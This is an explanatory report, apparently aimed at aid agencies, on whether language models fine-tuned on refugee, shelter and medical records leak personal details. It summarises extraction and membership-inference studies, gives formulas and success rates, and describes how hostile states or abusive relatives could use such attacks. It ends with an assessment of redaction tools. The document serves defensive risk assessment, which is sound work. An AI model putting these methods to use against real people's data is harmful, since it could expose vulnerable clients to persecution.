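Furukawa and Oprea tested that more common kind of training with their invented people. They started with real questions that Reddit users had posted about their health or legal problems, along with the answers. A language model then extended each exchange into a longer conversation in which the user asks for an email to a doctor, a court filing, a list of nearby clinics or other help that requires personal details. Each invented user had a name, address, phone number, email address and date of birth that fitted the age, sex and history in the original post. Each appeared in two or three conversations on average.

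The researchers deliberately put the personal details in the assistant's replies, as they would be in the examples for an agency's drafting assistant.

The researchers mainly used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained all its weights and kept the copy from the fifth pass through the training data, where the loss on held-out conversations was lowest, as a careful developer would. The simulated attacker could send requests and see token probabilities but had neither the weights nor the original model. The researchers recorded how often the right city, email address or date of birth was among the attacker's first 5, 25 or 50 candidates, and ran the same test on the original model. They left New York and Los Angeles out of the city test because the original model produced them for nearly everybody.

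The table gives the results for an attacker who knows only a person's name. It includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model that the researchers could fine-tune and query only through the company's interface.

| Conversations and model | Detail | Right answer among 50 guesses, original model | Right answer among 50 guesses, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen 7B | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
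| Medical, Qwen 7B | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Medical, Qwen 7B | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Legal, Qwen 7B | Email address | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| Legal, Qwen 7B | City | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| Legal, Qwen 7B | Date of birth | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Medical, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Medical, Gemini 2.5 Flash | City | 2.9% | 8.1% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the success rate for email addresses. The original model could already guess some of them from the person's name, a cue that Luo and colleagues warn about, and subtracting its score removes most of that effect. The remaining eight points may not all come from memorization. A single program generated all the invented addresses, and the model could have learned which endings and providers the program used most often. A model trained on a different set of invented people would have shown how much this matters, but the researchers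 compared only with the original model.

The highest figure in the table is the least alarming because the original model already had the right city among 50 guesses 30% of the time. The legal conversations involved only a few common cities, which made the right one easier to guess.

Dates of birth hardly leaked. On the medical data, the fine-tuned model's success rate was about 0.2%, the same as for 50 random guesses among all the dates in a 60-year span. An attacker who had the person's entire conversation, with only the personal details missing, succeeded 2.6% of the time with the main model and 3.0% with a Llama model of similar size from Meta. An attacker who knew the person's age and background succeeded 1.5% of the time. Picking 50 dates at random from the right year would do better, at about 14%. Dates are probably so hard to recover because they are strings of digits with no connection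 to the name, and many other people in the data share parts of them.

The researchers tested six levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker always had the person's name, and might also have their age and background, a few keywords about their problem, a two-sentence summary of it, or the whole conversation without the personal details. In another case, the attacker knew only the person's name, what kind of conversations the model had trained on, and how they were laid out.

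For email addresses in the medical data, the success rate rose from 16% with the name alone to about 21% with any of these additions. For cities, the attacker who knew only the type of conversation succeeded 22% of the time, about as often as the one who had the whole conversation. Fine-tuning accounted for about 15 points of each of those two figures, but fewer than 5 points of the name-only figure. This may be the study's most important result for an aid agency, because the layout of a registration interview isn't secret. Every refugee who has been through one knows roughly what the officer asks.

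The number of guesses also matters. With only five guesses, the attacker who knew just the name found 4.6% of email addresses using the fine-tuned model, compared with 2.5% using the original model. For cities, the figures were 2.5% and 0.4%.

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on how thoroughly the tester searches its answers. When the researchers sampled answers at random, a common method in earlier studies, the name-only attacker found 4% of email addresses in the medical data. A more thorough standard search found 10%. The researchers' own method found 16%, because it compares complete answers instead of dropping those with an improbable beginning. For cities and dates, it also discounts answers the model would give about anybody. An agency that declares a model safe because a few thousand sampled outputs contain no client's details is relying on the weakest of these tests.

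The researchers also tried giving the model eight public pairs of names and email addresses as examples, a technique from earlier research on public data, but this halved their method's success at extracting email addresses.

**Model size and maker.** Larger Qwen models leaked more. When an attacker had a summary of the person's problem and five guesses, fine-tuning changed the success rate for recovering email addresses by −0.6 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model, +4.8 in the 7-billion model and +13.8 in the 14-billion model. The Llama model leaked about as much as the Qwen model of similar size, while a DeepSeek model leaked far less. Nobody has explained the difference, so it would be unwise to choose a model because of it.

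The Gemini result shows that keeping the weights on a company's servers does not prevent extraction. Google's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens, so the researchers had to use a weaker version of their search, and email recovery still more than doubled. But this attacker had a developer's access and could see some probabilities. Someone who can only type questions into a finished tool and read the replies would presumably recover less, though the experiment did not test this.

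### German hospital letters

Szep and colleagues used real records, which are rarer than records of invented people. Besides the discharge summaries, they used 2,553 pathology reports from the same orthopaedic department of a Munich university hospital. The hospital's ethics board approved the work, and the researchers kept the data and the trained models inside the hospital. They masked the names in the follow-up plans that the models learned to write.

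The researchers assumed a well-informed attacker, like someone who holds the hospital's letters with the names blacked out. They gave the model the 50 or so tokens before each name, with or without the name's first letter. They counted a near match as correct, since a misspelled surname can still identify a patient.

Without the first letter, this attack recovered almost nothing from the smaller models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reproduced one name before fine-tuning and one after. For the pathology reports, the count was zero both times. The next table gives the results for the discharge summaries when the first letter was supplied, with the number of different names in brackets.

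| Model | Names reproduced, original | Names reproduced, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

Fine-tuning increased the count in all four models below 4 billion parameters and reduced it in all three larger ones. The researchers used four other random seeds to repeat the training run that gave the 91 in the first row, and got 29, 36, 36 and 36 names. These are still above the original model's 25, but the increase is much smaller than the first run suggested.

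Names were also the worst case. Across all types of personal detail, the smallest Llama model, when not given the first letter, answered correctly 0.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 0.6% afterwards. Most of the drop came from postcodes. The original model produced 775 correct postcodes, presumably by defaulting to common local codes, and the fine-tuned model produced 30.

As an untargeted measure, the researchers also counted every name in the output that appeared anywhere in the hospital's files. The smallest Llama model's count was 1,940 before fine-tuning and 1,604 afterwards. When they reworded the request, the fine-tuned model's count rose to as many as 46,186. They conclude that the simple test seriously understates what models have memorized.

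That conclusion seems too strong. With the same rewording, the original model, which had not trained on the letters, scored 45,637. Nearly all of these must be ordinary German names that happen to belong to some patient among tens of thousands. Such a list is of little use to an attacker, because it looks almost the same whether or not the model has trained on the hospital's letters. The rewording also did not help much with targeted attacks. Without the first letter, it never produced more than two correct names in the right place.

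The larger models did not leak more, partly because the original versions were already good at producing plausible German names, which left less for fine-tuning to add. The masking probably contributed as well. In the smallest Llama model, fine-tuning raised the number of placeholders in the output from 1,788 to 4,507, so the model often wrote a placeholder where a name belonged. This makes the name harder to extract, but it does not prove that the weights no longer contain it.

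Furukawa and Oprea found the opposite pattern, with the biggest increase in their biggest model. The two experiments differ in whether they trained all the weights or only adapters, whether they used invented people or real patients, and whether the details were in the replies or the inputs. The last difference is the most likely cause, but no experiment has varied it alone. Until one does, an agency has more reason to worry about a large model that drafts letters than about one that reads files and returns a category.

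### Repetition

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people who appear more often are easier to extract. Lukas and colleagues found that names leaked in proportion to how often they occurred, and that names that occurred only once sometimes leaked too. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship. Szep and colleagues found a weak one in the hospital letters, where the model reproduced a name one more time for roughly every 21 additional occurrences.

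Much of this depends on how often a detail appears in the data. Furukawa and Oprea note that details in their data occurred fewer than ten times each, while earlier studies included details that occurred 100 times or more. They also point out that repeating a phone number helps a model to produce it somewhere, but doesn't necessarily help the model to attach it to the right person. A registration table with one row per family is at the low end of this range, and the New York outreach notes, with hundreds of entries per client, are at the high end, where the older and more worrying result probably applies.

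The task a model is fine-tuned for can matter as much as how often a detail is repeated in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of repetition with 35,000 examples in which the model must list every personal detail in a passage, so writing out such details is its normal task. An agency could accidentally create the same setup if it fine-tuned a model on its own files to find names for staff to remove, because it would be teaching the model to output its clients' names.

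### How far this carries over to aid records

None of these experiments used refugee registrations, shelter files or asylum interviews, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same percentages for those records. Some differences make the risk lower than the published figures, and others make it higher.

**Invented identities.** Using invented people makes it possible to tell what fine-tuning added, but the tests covered only cities, email addresses and dates of birth. Many aid recipients have no email address, and a hostile party would be more interested in a phone number, a camp block or a village. The invented users had phone numbers, but the tests did not include them. Recovery of phone numbers might be low, as with dates of birth, because neither has any connection to the name. But this is only a guess, because a phone number, unlike a date, is unique to one person or household.

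Location is the bigger concern. In the city test, the model had to find one place among the many cities of the United States. Finding the right shelter is far easier if an agency has only a dozen, because someone who knows all of them only needs the model to rank them. That is closer to the test with 100 candidate names, which had the highest success rates. The city figures may therefore understate the danger to a woman in a shelter if her husband already has a list of shelters.

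**The attacker's knowledge.** The discharge-letter experiment assumes that the attacker has the text around each name. A stranger probably wouldn't have it, but a research partner who receives both the model and a de-identified copy of the files could, as could anyone who later steals them from that partner. Relatives and local officials may know more about a person than any of the simulated attackers did. However, few abusive relatives could use token probabilities. An attacker with that skill is more likely to be a state or someone it hires.

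An attacker has to sort true answers from false ones. A success rate "among 50 guesses" measures how often the right address is somewhere on the list, which researchers can check because they know the answer. An attacker can't tell from that rate which address is right, or whether the list contains it. If the rate is 16%, about 3 in every 1,000 guessed addresses are correct. Untargeted requests can be just as unproductive. When Luo and colleagues asked models trained on web text for lists of email addresses and phone numbers, fewer than 1% of the results were real, and many of the addresses were generic ones such as an organisation's information desk.

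Whether this protects anyone depends on how easily the attacker can check the model's answers. Sending 50 emails is easy, and a state that controls the phone companies can look up any number, but visiting 50 addresses takes time and attracts attention. The attacker could also compare the answers with a leaked list or an informant's account, and a weak clue from the model might then be enough to confirm a suspicion. Someone who only wants to know whether a person is in the files may not need to extract any records.

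Wrong answers are also dangerous, but the published rates do not measure this risk. An armed group that does not check the guesses may act on all 50, and could harm people whose data the agency never held.

This applies to models trained on unredacted text. Agencies that remove names first assume that the remaining details identify nobody, and whether they are right is a separate question.

### Languages

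Most of the people in these records do not speak English or German, and there is little evidence on languages beyond the major European ones. Szep and colleagues compared seven European languages, using synthetic financial documents instead of the hospital letters. They trained the same small model three times on all seven languages together. Names in English and Spanish were the easiest to extract and those in German, Italian and Swedish the hardest, with typical gaps of two to four percentage points. The differences were larger than chance would explain, but the dataset repeats stock names such as "John Doe", so some of the gap may come from how its makers generated the names in each language.

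Luo and colleagues tested models in 32 languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Tamil, and found no systematic link between how much a model leaked and how much text existed in the language. Their largest model correctly completed about 1% of email addresses in both Swahili and English when given the text that came before them. When given only a person's name, it produced correct addresses for languages written in non-Latin scripts only if the name was in Latin letters. These tests did not involve fine-tuning on private records.

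Their 32 languages do not include Rohingya, Dari, Pashto, Somali, Tigrinya or Burmese. No one appears to have published a measurement of extraction from a model fine-tuned on personal records in any of these languages, and it is hard to say whether extraction would be easier or harder.

Names from such languages are improbable to most models, so training adjusts the model more strongly to fit them. The original model would also produce few of them unprompted, so a name that comes out of the fine-tuned model is more likely to be a real client's. In the German data, most of the noise that hid the patients came from the model's familiarity with German names, and a Tigrinya speaker might not have that protection. However, tokenizers tend to split unfamiliar names into more pieces, and the model has to get each piece right. That may not help much, since the unprotected GPT-2 models of Lukas and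 colleagues leaked long details as well as short ones. Aid workers also spell the same name in several ways in Latin letters, so each spelling occurs less often, but a hostile party who knows the family would recognise any of them.

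## Can someone learn whether a particular person was in the training data?

A model can expose a client even if it never produces their name. Suppose a security service obtains a model that a legal-aid group trained only on its asylum interviews. If the service can establish that a particular woman's interview was in the training data, it knows, without reading the interview, that she has asked another state for protection and has probably described what her own government did to her. Membership in the training data is just as revealing when the data are a women's shelter's files or witness statements about a militia.

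Technical papers tend to illustrate this with milder cases. *SoK* (2024), a review of ways to protect fine-tuned models, gives the example of a loan-approval model, where membership reveals that someone applied for a loan. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, mention a model fine-tuned only on people with a rare disease. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, deliberately built such a dataset and trained a model on it. The dataset contained only patients whose notes showed at least one of six diagnoses or events: depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. Anyone who learned that a patient was in it would know that at least one of the six applied to them.

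The harm from learning that someone was in the training data depends on how narrowly the agency chose the records. Being on a list of everyone who received food in a district reveals much less than being on a list of a specialised organisation's clients, and the organisations with the most vulnerable clients tend to be the most specialised.

### How the test works

Researchers usually study membership inference by splitting a set of records at random and training a model on one half. They then show an attacker records from both halves in random order. The attacker uses the model to compute a score for each record, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the score passes a chosen threshold.

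The simplest score is the loss, the measure of how improbable the model rates a text. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever

$$L(x) < \tau$$

where x is the record and τ is the threshold. The trouble is that some texts are easy for any model. A note that reads "Client did not attend, will call again next week" has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The chemistry teacher's account of her brother's arrest may have a high loss even if it did.

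A better score compares the model with a reference model that never trained on the record:

$$s(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the probability the fine-tuned model gives the whole text, and p_ref(x) is the probability the reference model gives it. A predictable text is probable under both models, so its score stays near zero. The public model before fine-tuning can serve as the reference.

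The most demanding version is the likelihood-ratio test, which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2022. The attacker gathers data resembling the training data and trains many reference models, each on a different random half. For any given record, about half of the reference models trained on it and half did not. This gives the attacker two sets of losses, which they summarise as two bell curves with means μ and standard deviations σ. They then compare how well each curve fits the loss ℓ that the real target model gives the record:

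$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the reference models that trained on a record give it an average loss of 1.8, the others give it 2.4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The target model gives the record a loss of 1.9, which is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second, so Λ = e^(3.125 − 0.125) = e³ ≈ 20. The observed loss is therefore about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The calculation resembles Feldman's comparison of a model trained with and without a record, except that the attacker starts with the model and infers whether the record was used.

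*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that needs much less computation because it trains no models. The test uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly. Fine-tuning affects these tokens most, so they give the clearest evidence that the model was trained on a particular text. The test compares the tokens' log-probabilities in the fine-tuned and original models, then divides the total of the increases by the total of the decreases. It needs one run through each of the two models per record.

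### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers describe a test by its true positive rate, the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. A looser threshold raises both.

Many papers instead summarise a test by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This average can be badly misleading. If a model has memorised 10% of its clients so thoroughly that the test ranks them above every non-member, and the test is pure guesswork for the other 90%, the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That looks almost harmless, although the attacker can identify one client in ten as a member with certainty. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate would show this risk.

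In experiments by Ilić and colleagues, two tests on fine-tuned models both had an AUC of 0.84, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one identified 17.6% of members and the other 3.8%.

Neither rate gives the probability that a flagged person is a member, because that also depends on what share of the suspects are members. In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) object that the usual even split between members and non-members does not resemble what a real attacker faces. Suppose a security service has 1,000 suspects, 50 of whom are in an agency's training data. Its test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%.

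- Of the 50 members, the test flags 10%, or 5 people.
- Of the 950 others, it flags 1%, or 9 or 10 people.

So the service has 14 or 15 names, and a flagged person is a member about one time in three:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.10}{50 \times 0.10 + 950 \times 0.01} = \frac{5}{14.5} \approx 34\%$$

Before the test, each suspect had a 5% chance of being a member. If the service had started with 10,000 suspects and the same 50 members, there would be about 100 false alarms, and only 5% of the people flagged would be members.

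### A hostile party that doesn't mind mistakes

A one-in-three chance would not be enough for a court to convict anybody, but a persecuting state might well detain all 14 or 15 people, even though nine or ten of them would not be in the data. The state would still do much better than chance, since picking that many suspects at random would find fewer than one member on average.

An attacker starts with some odds that a person is in the data, and a positive result multiplies those odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 10. For the security service, odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, or about 34%. An abusive former husband is checking only one person. If a friend's remark has already made him think there is a 50% chance that his ex-wife went to a certain shelter, the same positive result raises his estimate to 91%. A weak test is therefore most dangerous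 when the attacker already knows a good deal. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record or person can change the result of a computation, works partly by capping this multiplier.

A negative result does not rule out that a person was in the training data. In the example, the test fails to flag 45 of the 50 people who were, so a person it doesn't flag still has a 4.6% chance of being in the data.

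Judging a test at a very low false positive rate is the right way to find out whether a model exposes some people with near certainty. But a party that tolerates mistakes can loosen its threshold and accept a smaller multiplier to catch more people, so an agency should also look at the results for looser thresholds.

### Why the evidence on large models was so confused

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether these tests work on language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they did barely better than guessing when applied to large models and their original training data. Such a model typically trains on each text about once among billions of others, so any one text leaves little trace. The training data and the held-out data also overlapped substantially, and it is hard to classify a text as outside the training data if the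 model trained on something nearly identical.

Other papers reported much better results, but many of their benchmarks had a serious flaw. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles written before 1 January 2017 as members and articles written after 1 January 2023 as non-members, so the two groups differ in obvious ways that have nothing to do with the model. Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counted words, without using the language model. It identified 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack on the benchmark.

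*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison. Developers shuffle the training text before they start, so the text used before a given moment in training resembles the text used after it. The researchers took copies of open models from late in their first pass through the data, and treated the text already used as members and the text still to come as non-members. Word-counting classifiers now scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as they should when the two groups are alike. Six published attacks on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored in the same range, and none was significantly better than chance. The researchers left out the likelihood-ratio test because it would have required training too many large models.

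For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. The likelihood-ratio test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models in the ordinary way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Half of all the candidate texts were in the training data, so even a place in this top group multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. In the example of the 1,000 suspects, that would raise the chance from 5% to about 12%.

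When the researchers trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Ten passes raised another model's AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Repeated training is much closer to what an agency does when it fine-tunes for several passes on a few hundred or a few thousand records, although the researchers used millions of texts.

Their study also shows that membership inference can succeed on texts that are hard to extract. The researchers estimated that extracting even the easiest of the 713 correctly identified texts would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An agency that has tried and failed to extract its clients' details has therefore learned very little about whether somebody could confirm that a client is in the data.

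### Fine-tuned models

Membership tests work much better on fine-tuned models. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), an overview of privacy risks in language models, attributes this to smaller datasets and repeated passes over the data. The strongest recent measurements come from Ilić and colleagues (January 2026). They fine-tuned each model for three passes, usually on 10,000 short texts, and kept the copy with the lowest loss on held-out data. They then tested that copy on the training texts and 10,000 others from the same source.

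The next table applies their results to the example of 1,000 suspects, 50 of them members. It assumes that the attacker has the right text for every suspect.

| Model and training | Training data | False positive rate | Members caught | Members and non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, adapter | News (XSum) | 1% | 1.5% | 1 and 10 | 7% |
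| Llama-2, adapter | News (XSum) | 1% | 17.6% | 9 and 10 | 48% |
| Llama-2, adapter | News (AG News) | 1% | 46.7% | 23 and 10 | 71% |
| GPT-2, all weights | News (XSum) | 1% | 82.6% | 41 and 10 | 81% |
| Llama-2, all weights | News (XSum) | 1% | 99.0% | 50 and 10 | 84% |
| Llama-2, all weights | News (XSum) | 0.1% | 98.1% | 49 and 1 | 98% |

With full fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model in the last row exposes nearly everybody. These figures are strong evidence that membership inference is a practical concern, at least when an attacker has the text, the token probabilities and the original model.

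Adapters helped at every model size, but less for larger models. They reduced the number of members detected 55-fold for GPT-2 and only about 6-fold for Llama-2. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the training method mainly determines the risk. That seems too simple, since the adapter results for Llama-2 alone ranged from 9.4% on Wikipedia text to 46.7% on a collection of short news items. They also tried only one adapter setting. Brief training didn't remove the risk either. In a separate run with a larger version of GPT-2 and 1,000 members, the test detected 54% of members after one pass and 90% after three.

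The test is least reliable for unusually short or long texts. The texts it wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94 tokens, against 363 for all the texts outside the training data, and the training texts it missed were longer than average. One-line registration entries might therefore produce more false alarms than full pages of case notes.

A study of a real medical model seems to contradict these results. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about hospital records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. The loss test had an AUC of 0.54 and identified 1.46% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is hardly better than guessing. Rewording the questions and answers made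 no real difference (1.59%), so an attacker apparently doesn't need the exact wording, though the test detected little even with it.

This result may reflect the test more than the model. Ilić and colleagues ran the same simple loss test on the adapter-trained Llama-2 model in the table's third row, and it identified 1.6% of members, while their own test identified 46.7%. Llemr may leak less because it takes in patients' histories as coded events instead of ordinary text, but a stronger test is needed to tell. A reassuring audit also goes out of date as tests improve. On one model trained on Wikipedia text, the best earlier method identified 17.5% of members and a newer one identified 66.3%.

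Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) found in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* that fine-tuning a model on machine-written text, which can seem safer, made it easier to identify members of the original model's training data.

### From a record to a person

The tests described so far assume that the attacker already has the record, or something very close to it. This is a strange assumption for a hostile party, because someone who has a woman's shelter file hardly needs a model to learn that it exists. There are exceptions: a research partner with de-identified files might use such a test to check which file belongs to whom, and a state could try to reconstruct a registration entry from its own population register. But for most hostile parties, the more realistic goal is to learn whether the model trained on anything about a certain person.

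Kandpal and colleagues tested a version of this that they call user inference. The attacker has several texts by the person, none of which needs to be in the training data, and averages the comparison with a reference model over all m of them:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

If the model trained on other texts by the same person, it should have picked up some of their vocabulary, subjects and habits, and should assign the new texts slightly higher probability than the reference model does. The difference on a single text is weak evidence, but the average over many texts is stronger evidence.

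The researchers fine-tuned models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on Reddit comments, news articles and the Enron emails. They left some people out of the training data and, for everyone else, reserved a tenth of the texts for the attacker. In some cases the test almost perfectly separated the people in the training data from those left out. A phrase or email signature that appeared in all of a person's texts improved the AUC by up to 40%.

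An asylum applicant may have told the same story to a lawyer, a journalist and an aid worker, and may have posted parts of it online. A hostile party with two of those versions could test whether a model was trained on the applicant's interview. The test applies less directly to case notes, because the caseworker writes them about the client. It might identify the caseworkers and interpreters whose writing the model learned from, some of whom are local staff and in danger themselves. Kandpal and colleagues did not study people who are only written about.

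A study by Ronaghi and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They further trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for three passes on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices, with the names left in. For each of the six diagnoses, they assembled 400 patients, half of whom were in the training data. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes, and about half the patients in each half had the diagnosis. They then gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note correctly disclosed the diagnosis.

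An attacker who knew only public facts, such as the patient's age, occupation and number of children, did no better with patients in the training data than with other patients. The difference in AUC between the two groups measures how much being in the training data increased the risk to patients. Adding the name and a list of medicines made almost no difference, with an AUC at most 0.024 higher for patients in the training data. When the attacker knew what appears on an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice), the AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, and 0.32 higher for HIV.

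Refugees and benefit claimants carry similar slips of paper that show a date, an office and often an official's name. A soldier at a checkpoint or a relative could read one.

The setting is close to a worst case, with unredacted notes and a model that had no further training as a chatbot. Every HIV disclosure the model made to an attacker with the appointment details was correct, but this precision should be interpreted with care because nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with fewer than 1% in the training data as a whole. As with the 1,000 suspects, false alarms would matter much more for an attacker who worked through a whole list of patients.

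Another attack needs only the model's written replies, a person's name and a list of 20 related names to use as clues. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) repeatedly questioned models about a person using different clues and measured how consistent the replies were. They expected a model that had learned about the person to keep giving the same facts, and a model that hadn't to make up different details each time. Their best AUC was 0.97.

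This figure is impressive but probably doesn't carry over to aid records. The members were people with their own Wikipedia pages, who probably appeared in many places in the training data. The non-members were invented by joining halves of two real names, and their clues came from unrelated pages. Only the members' clues belonged together, which could make replies about them more consistent whether or not the model had memorised anything about them. This is a subtler form of the flaw in the Wikipedia benchmark. There seems to be no comparable test on private individuals who appear in only a few case files.

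### Who is most exposed

Some people are much easier to detect than others, and the people in most danger are often among them. Kandpal and colleagues derived a limit on the average score for a person u in an idealised version of their test:

$$\bar{T}_u \le \alpha_u\,\chi^2(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u})$$

Here α_u is the person's share of the training data, and χ² measures how much their texts differ from everybody else's. If a person contributes little and writes like the rest, the score stays near zero and the test fails. The test works better on someone with hundreds of outreach notes in a small dataset, because their share is large, and on a speaker of a minority dialect or the survivor of an unusual event, because their texts differ from the rest. The researchers' experiments were consistent with this. Hayes and colleagues also found that longer texts and texts with rarer words were often easier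 to identify as members.

Differences in exposure between groups predate language models. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) reported that models fit their few minority examples too closely, which makes them less accurate for minorities and reveals more about who was in the data. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) measured each group's exposure by adapting the likelihood-ratio test to compare each person only with others from the same group. They defined disparate vulnerability as the gap between the most and least exposed groups. They found differences between groups that an overall average hides, and cite earlier studies in which underrepresented groups were often easier to identify.

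Their models were decision trees, random forests and small neural networks trained on tables about people, so the results are more relevant to an eligibility score computed from registration data than to a chatbot. Their measure averages a group's true positive rate with its true negative rate (the share of non-members that the test correctly identifies). Like an overall AUC, this average can obscure a few very exposed individuals inside a group, a problem Knolle and colleagues found in medical models.

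Test results for a single person are unstable. Hayes and colleagues found that for many texts, changing only the random order of the training data could flip the result from member to non-member. One favourable test on one copy of a model is therefore weak evidence that a particular client is safe.

Members of a small minority are also at a disadvantage if a large share of the group is in the data, and no test of the model will reveal this. Suppose a government's register lists 200 adults from a persecuted group in one district, and 40 of them are in an agency's data. The test that gave the security service a one-in-three chance of being right about each flagged name would now flag four people who are in the data and one or two who aren't, so the chance would be 71%. If the model has also memorized this group's records more strongly, so that the test catches 20% of the people in the data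 instead of 10%, the chance is 83%.

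## Does removing names and addresses before training protect people?

Removing names before training is the obvious defence against these leaks. A model can't memorize a name it never trained on, so a security service that asked it about a suspect by name would get nothing tied to that person. The Lebanese suicide helpline removed names before it gave researchers any transcripts. How well this works depends on how many identifiers the removal software finds and how much the remaining text reveals about who the person is.

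### How redaction software works

Redaction software searches a text for identifying details and replaces those it finds with placeholders. The simplest tools use patterns (a run of ten digits is probably a phone number) and lists of known names and places. Others use a model trained on texts in which people have marked the names, and it can often recognise an unfamiliar name from the words around it. The newest tools use a large language model to find the details. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft that several of the studies below tested, combines patterns with a trained model.

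If such a tool worked perfectly on the invented child-welfare note about Dana Whitlock, the result would look like this:

> Home visit, family ID NUMBER. PERSON and her son (age 7) have moved to LOCATION. He starts at the primary school by the canal on Monday. She asks that the father, a long-distance driver, not learn the new address.

The father could still wait outside the school.

Researchers score these tools by recall, the share of real identifiers that the tool finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are real. F1 combines the two:

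$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A tool that masks every word has a recall of 1, but if only a tenth of the words are identifiers, its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

The UN's humanitarian office runs the Humanitarian Data Exchange, an open platform where aid organisations share datasets. The platform bans personal identifiers, but survey tables can still make people identifiable, so staff check every upload by hand. *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI* (Hulsebos, 2025) reports a test of automatic checks that the office's data centre developed with CWI, a Dutch research institute. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for Presidio and 0.54 to 0.56 for a Google product. Its precision was also 0.78, so its recall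 must have been about the same, meaning it missed roughly one sensitive item in five.

That test covered tables, where a column heading often reveals the contents, so it is weak evidence about interviews and case notes. A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025), also shows why F1 is a poor guide for an agency. They labelled 2,061 columns from 66 tables by hand. The two standard tools found 62% and 63% of the sensitive columns. The combination of language models with the best F1 (0.88) found 86%. A single open model had a lower F1 (0.82) and raised more false alarms, but it found 94%, which is better for people in hiding.

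Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio on the free text of their invented medical and legal conversations. The results were almost identical for the two sets.

| Detail | Share that Presidio masked | Share of its masks that covered a real detail of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

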